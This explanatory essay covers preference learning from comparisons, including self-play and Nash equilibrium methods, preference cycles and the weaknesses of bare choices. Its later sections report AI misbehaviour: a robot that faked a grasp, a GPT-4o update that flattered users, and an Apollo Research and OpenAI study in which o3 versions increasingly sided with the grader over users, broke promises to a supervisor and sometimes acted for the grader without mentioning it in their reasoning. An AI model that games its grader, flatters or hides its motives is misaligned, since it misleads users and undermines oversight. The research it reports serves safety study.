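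This is nearly the rule in Christiano's post, which defines a candidate's fitness as its average comparison with the current population. In practice, Swamy and colleagues use the last 10 to 100 behaviours as the population and divide a behaviour's reward equally among its steps. For language models, the comparisons would have to be between answers to the same prompt, so the policy would need to generate several answers to each prompt.

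Swamy and colleagues also prove Christiano's remark that one learner can play both sides. If two copies of a learner start out identical and play against each other, both face the same problem, because swapping the players only flips the sign of the payoff. They therefore make the same update and stay identical in every round, so the second copy is unnecessary.

Neither paper cites the post, though both cite the 2017 paper that Christiano co-wrote. Swamy and colleagues credit the equilibrium to the earlier work on voting and dueling bandits.

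The experiments used preferences generated by a program. In one, three groups, each with consistent preferences, together produced a cycle among three options. Self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option. On simulated robotics tasks with a true reward, self-play matched or beat the reward model. When the program flipped some of the comparisons at random, self-play did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages over many noisy comparisons, while the win share of a single behaviour averages over far fewer.

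Removing the reward model does not by itself solve the game. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO's best policy can differ from the equilibrium, because DPO still assumes underlying scores. SP3O (2026) trains on comparisons of segments of behaviour without a reward model, but this is also different from solving the game.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Christiano wrote that his training rules lead to the equilibrium "if they converge". Rock-paper-scissors shows why they may not converge. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and a policy plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Against this policy, rock averages 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. A common training rule multiplies each move's probability by exp(ηc), where c is the move's average payoff and η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities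 to sum to 1.

Paper becomes more common, which makes scissors profitable, which later makes rock profitable again. The policy never settles because the product of the three probabilities can't increase. That product is 1/27 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the multiplications leave the product unchanged, and the rescaling can only reduce it. The policy circles the equilibrium with tiny steps and spirals away from it with larger ones.

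Averaging over time solves this. With tiny steps, each move's probability returns to its starting value after a full circle, so the move's average payoff over the circle must be zero. This average equals the move's payoff against the average policy. In rock-paper-scissors, only the equilibrium gives every move a payoff of zero, so the average policy must be the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot whose preferences formed a cycle around a ring of positions. The robot's final position kept moving around the ring during training, and only the average over training matched the equilibrium.

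Their general guarantee also covers only the average of all the policies from training, and halving the remaining error can take four times as many rounds. To use that average, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. The guarantee doesn't cover the practical version of their algorithm, which returns the single policy that does best on validation data.

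The penalty can also stop the circling. It pulls the policy towards the original model at every step, which turns the circle into an inward spiral if the steps are small enough. But it also moves the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the original model plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With β = 0.5, the new equilibrium is about 46% rock, 32% paper and 22% scissors. With β = 0.05, it is 34%, 35% and 31%, much closer to a third each, but the pull that stops the circling is also weaker.

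Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's final policy approaches the penalised equilibrium. After T steps, the KL distance between them is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With the β of 0.008 and the 10,000 steps in their experiments, this bound is 12.5, which is too loose to be very useful. The proof also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a neural network.

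### Newer methods

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds a trial step. The algorithm tentatively updates the policy, measures how each answer would do against the updated policy, then returns to the original policy and uses those results to make the real update. In rock-paper-scissors, this means responding to where the opponent is heading, which counteracts the outward spiral. The distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step, much faster than in the guarantee for Nash-MD.

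However, the proof requires a step size below 1 divided by twice the number of possible answers. That is workable for a game with three moves, but a language model has so many possible answers that the guaranteed progress is practically zero. In tests with a model of about 2 billion parameters, EGPO beat the original model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD, and won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. The tests used the same judge as training, and all the competing methods were also designed to solve the game, so the results don't show an advantage over reward models.

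*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) gives a convergence proof for plain self-play that holds only if the penalty for moving away from the original model is strong enough. The paper's method, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy, which steadies training without tying the final result more closely to the original model.

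The language experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model and used a separate, larger model to judge the answers. Nash Prox beat plain self-play 56% of the time. It beat online DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh answers and assumes that scores explain preferences, only 53% of the time. Online DPO also beat plain self-play 53% of the time. On an artificial game with built-in cycles, online DPO failed to converge. The smaller difference on language tasks suggests that cycles matter much less there, or that the judge rarely produces them.

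Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with a self-play method and report that it consistently outperformed earlier preference-based methods. Their loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, but measures drift from a blend of the original model and the policy's previous version. The method is therefore more like repeated DPO than its derivation from a game suggests. Swamy and colleagues note that repeated DPO or RLHF may also reach the equilibrium on average if the comparisons are fresh and the updates frequent enough.

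### How much cycles matter in practice

The case for these methods depends on how often real preferences form cycles. Both founding papers cite Tversky (1969) on cycles in individual preferences, and Swamy and colleagues also cite May (1954) on groups. Munos and colleagues trained on human comparisons but did not report how many cycles the data contained. Their preference model's 2-point advantage in accuracy is weak evidence that scores miss little about people's preferences, although the test set included only comparisons that people were confident about.

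Their results with the PaLM 2 judge do contain cycles. PaLM 2 preferred the RLHF model to the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model to a model with averaged weights 51.2% of the time, and the averaged model to the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points, so the cycle could easily be due to chance. Every cycle is among five of the 14 policies, whose win rates against each other are within 2 points of 50%. The other policies fall into a consistent order.

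Zhou and colleagues say that their judge's preferences were non-transitive, because one method did worse than Nash-MD against the original model but beat Nash-MD directly. These results don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the original model. The three can be ranked with that method first, Nash-MD second and the original model last.

Preferences among policies can form a cycle even when judgments of individual answers do not. Munos and colleagues give an example based on a puzzle about dice. One policy produces answers worth 2, 4 or 9 at random, another 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 5 times out of 9. Yet every answer has a fixed score, and a policy that always gave the answer worth 9 would beat all three.

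Cycles among individual answers can also come from random mistakes. If a judge has a consistent ranking of three answers but gets each comparison wrong 25% of the time, independently, the three comparisons will form a cycle about 19% of the time, compared with 25% for a judge who answers at random. A count of cycles is therefore weak evidence of truly cyclic preferences unless the judges repeat each comparison. Repetition removes the cycles caused by random mistakes and leaves the real ones.

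If most cycles are noise, a single score has clear advantages. It averages out mistakes, and developers can use it with any standard algorithm. It also requires fewer evaluations, since scoring eight answers takes eight while comparing every pair takes 28.

Some training methods compare answers with each other but still use scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for language models, generates several answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how its score compares with the group's average. Subtracting the average doesn't change the order of the answers, so GRPO with ordinary scores cannot represent a cycle. If a judge compared the answers in pairs and each answer's reward were its share of wins, GRPO would be very similar to Swamy and colleagues' method.

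### What an average win rate hides

Solving the game can also hide serious failures that have nothing to do with cycles, because these methods maximise an average win rate, as Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. For example, two policies could both average 60% if one wins 60% of comparisons on every kind of prompt, while the other wins only 15% on the tenth of prompts where safety matters most and 65% on the rest.

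In theory, an exact equilibrium without the penalty would at least tie on every prompt, because a policy can treat each prompt separately. A real network has limited capacity, so it may do worse on rare prompts in order to do better on common ones. Disagreement between people is a problem even in theory, because an answer that half of the judges love and half find harmful can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable.

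Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes and prove that one policy playing against itself can still find the equilibrium. In their experiments, the new measure improved win rates on safety with no statistically significant loss in the overall preference win rate.

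## Where learning from comparisons goes wrong

Reward models and game-based methods both define good behaviour by the judge's answers. They handle contradictory answers differently, but neither corrects answers that are consistently wrong. A choice alone also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Recent experiments cast doubt on the claim that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

### Judges who know less than the agent

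In an essay on designing rewards, Christiano wrote that training an agent on an overseer's evaluations requires the overseer to be better informed than the agent about what is good. The agent's best guess at the overseer's evaluation of an action is then also its best guess at the action's real value. If the agent has relevant information that the overseer lacks, the two guesses can differ, and training rewards the agent for following the overseer's evaluation.

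In Christiano's example, an agent asked to draw a picture copies an existing one with a few changes, which is a bad result if originality matters. The agent needed to look at only one picture, but an overseer would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent can miss the copy, because the agent's computation contains evidence about the picture's origin that the overseer may not have.

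Comparing two pictures does not solve this. Comparisons cancel errors that affect both options, as in the coffee example, but the overseer's mistake here affects only the copy. Suppose the overseer correctly values an original picture at 0.6 but values a copy at 0.9 when it is worth only 0.2. The overseer prefers the copy by 0.3 but should prefer the original by 0.4. If both pictures are copies, the comparison gives the agent no reason to stop copying.

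Training also makes such mistakes more common. Suppose 1% of an agent's answers contain a flaw that judges miss, and these answers win 75% of their comparisons with sound ones. If each round of training pairs answers at random and copies the winners, flawed answers are in the majority after 11 rounds. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, describes the same process, in which feedback discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss. One participant objects that raters also reward a lot of behaviour that really is good, which should shape the agent too. The other replies that ratings only need to be roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are far off in some situations.

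In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Amodei and colleagues could fix this only because somebody noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

People can also prefer answers that are bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been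 limiting flattery.

Thumbs ratings are judgments of single answers, so the episode is not direct evidence against comparisons. But OpenAI's tests before release, in which a small number of users try a new model, also did not reveal the problem. The measures in these tests include side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs ratings, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

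### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn to flatter without representing the judge at all, since flattery may simply be a style that wins comparisons. More worryingly, a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when it conflicts with what users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

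The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If R is the share of programs written in the first style, the measure is

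gap = R(grader rewards it, users oppose it) − R(grader opposes it, users prefer it).

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The opposing party is essential because in early trials without one, models inferred that users probably liked whatever the grader liked, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please users.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, on average, over 14 coding tests. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leadership. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

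Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often the model then broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
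| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For one model, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. For the other, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. These increases make it more plausible that the method measures a real tendency.

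The main evidence comes from a single training run, and the invented documents described an automated code grader rather than people comparing answers. Nobody has shown that training on human comparisons has the same effect. But there is no obvious reason comparisons would prevent it, since a model that can predict a judge's choices can win comparisons as easily as it can earn high scores.

### Giving the judge more to go on

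Christiano's main reply was to let the overseer see how the agent chose its action. For example, if the agent looked at a painting while it drew, the overseer could look at that painting too. He hoped that an agent could exploit an overseer's blind spots only if the overseer didn't know how the agent had chosen its action.

Copying is harder to detect if the agent memorised the painting during training, because the copy is then stored somewhere in millions of network weights. The agent could learn to explain itself, but an honest explanation sometimes lowers its rating. Training can also happen to produce answers that exploit a judge's weakness without the agent planning to, in which case the agent's reasoning contains no plan for the overseer to find.

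Today's reasoning models write out a chain of thought, which gives an overseer a useful but incomplete record of their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of cases, therefore, they took such an action without mentioning the grader in their reasoning.

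An overseer could also reject any action it does not understand. Christiano objected that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent forced to avoid them would be less useful than one trained by a less careful developer.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who won. Like Christiano's comparison game, this is a zero-sum game in which one system can play both sides. The difference is that each player can point out flaws in the other's case. In the picture example, the opponent can show the judge the painting that the agent copied. The judge then has to compare two pictures instead of searching through every painting the agent could have copied. This helps only if the opponent can find the original, which is more likely when both players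 are copies of the same network.

Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. The result therefore shows that debate can make up for missing information, but it is less informative about questions that a judge could not understand even with all the evidence.

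### What a bare choice leaves out

Even a well-informed judge who reports only which option is better leaves out how much better it is. Suppose two people prefer answer A by 1 point each and a third prefers B by 10 points. A wins the vote two to one, although B is ahead by 8 points in total. If each person reports only +1 or −1, the average comparison favours A by ⅓, and the equilibrium strategy is to always choose A. A Bradley–Terry model also ranks A higher, because it converts A's win rate of two thirds into a score advantage of log 2, or 0.69. More votes from similar people would only make that estimate more certain.

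*Optimizing with comparisons* accepts this loss because no alternative reliably outperforms an action played at equilibrium. This argument is reasonable when one overseer chooses one action at a time. If A is better than every alternative, it does not matter by how much. The strength of a preference matters when a method has to combine several people's preferences, weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one, or give up quality in one situation to improve it in another. In the three-person example, A satisfies Christiano's guarantee but is the worse choice by total points.

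Training a language model involves many trade-offs between situations, because the same network answers every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In their proof, one model answers a medical question better and the other answers a question of style better. Two developers agree on which answer to each question is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their comparison data are identical, so any method picks the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

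The theorem shows that a method must fail for some preferences, not that it usually fails. It also depends on which questions the judges answer. If the developers compared the two models as wholes, their choices would differ and reveal the trade-off. The problem therefore comes from comparing answers one prompt at a time, not from comparison itself.

Bradley–Terry scores are based on how often people choose each answer, which measures how easily they recognise a difference rather than how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The model therefore treats the two improvements as equally large.

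### Measuring strength in dollars

Christiano's comparison function C can express how strongly one action is preferred to another, but that strength needs a unit. In his later post on rewards, he suggested a fixed one, such as a dollar in the user's bank account. The overseer asks how many dollars would make the user indifferent between action a and action a′. Because an extra dollar means less to someone who has just received thousands, Christiano preferred to ask what chance of replacing a with a′ is worth one dollar. If a 1% chance is worth $1, replacing a with a′ is worth $100.

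When the agent is unsure what the user wants, the unit used to measure preferences can change which option looks better. Suppose it is equally likely that the user would give up 10 dollars or 10 minutes to get option *a* over option *a′*, or that the user cares little about money and would give up 100 dollars or 1 minute to get *a′* over *a*. Measured in dollars, *a′* is better by 45 on average. Measured in minutes, *a* is better by 4.5. The same problem arises when an agent serves many users, because measuring in dollars gives more weight to people who care less about money. Christiano suggested using a mix as the unit, such as a minute of the user's time plus 0.1% of a day's income, because its value should vary less.

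Developers can also use the strength of preferences to decide which cases to train on. Suppose one decision in 10,000 has $10,000 at stake and the rest have $1 each. The rare decisions matter about as much in total as all the others, but an agent trained on a random sample hardly ever encounters one. Christiano's solution was to include high-stakes decisions more often in training and scale down their rewards by the same factor. Comparisons that record only which option was preferred don't show which decisions are high-stakes.

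Whitfill and Slocum tried the dollar yardstick on language models. Five people looked at more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to get the better one. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. If m is the stated amount, the training loss for a pair with preferred answer w and other answer l is

(β log(π(w|x)/ρ(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/ρ(l|x)) − m)².

The first two terms are the difference in implied reward that DPO uses. DPO pushes this difference in the direction of the choice, while the new loss pushes it towards a target size, which is larger for more important improvements.

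In the simplest test, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. The new method picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. With a real language model, the evidence is weaker:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
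| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method loses accuracy on style and gains some on substance, which fits the theory. But both methods are close to chance on the first measure, and the researchers report no margins of error for these figures. Changing the penalty strength β moved the new method's result on the first measure from 34% to 65%, far more than the difference between the methods in the table.

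The amounts were also hypothetical. To combine the five people's answers, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This stops a rater who names large amounts from dominating, but it assumes that everyone cares equally strongly on average, which is the question at issue in the three-person example. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question in their theory by treating the preferences as those of a single developer.

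### Comparisons against scores

The 2017 experiment with synthetic labels left open whether judges are more reliable when they compare than when they score. Testing this requires judges to evaluate the same material both ways. Much of the recent work uses AI judges, which now supply many of the comparisons used in training.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open language models judge answers both by comparing them in pairs and by scoring them singly from 1 to 7. They recorded which answers each judge preferred on a set of 80 conversation questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The first two columns of results show how often the rewrite reversed the judge's preference. The last two come from a separate test using pairs of answers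 that followed their formatting instructions equally well, so the right result was a tie.

| Judge | Reversals, comparisons | Reversals, scores | Ties, comparisons | Ties, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3, 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Tripathi and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and combined the results, much as Christiano had recommended, so the order of the answers does not explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that comparing two options removes whatever they have in common, which is what makes comparisons attractive, but leaves the differences, including irrelevant ones. For example, when two answers are equally good, a confident tone may be the only difference between them.

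A low reversal rate doesn't necessarily mean a judge is good, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a judgment. The researchers therefore also tested whether judges could recognise the better answer. They used answers that broke one, two or all three of their formatting instructions, which a program can check. With plain answers, comparisons and scores both usually identified the one that followed the instructions. When the faulty answer sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate.

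This is good evidence against comparisons for tasks with clear criteria, at least with these judges. It is weaker evidence against them for open-ended tasks, because the conversation test had no correct answer and some of the rewrites may have been real improvements. The four judges are also much weaker than current models, and the study left out the GPT models, partly because they strongly favoured answers in certain positions.

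In *Peering through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024) collected both scores and comparisons from human and AI annotators, and the two were often inconsistent about which answer was better. The human annotators gave higher scores to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they compared answers directly. In that study, scoring drew people's attention to a superficial feature, the reverse of what Tripathi and colleagues found with AI judges.
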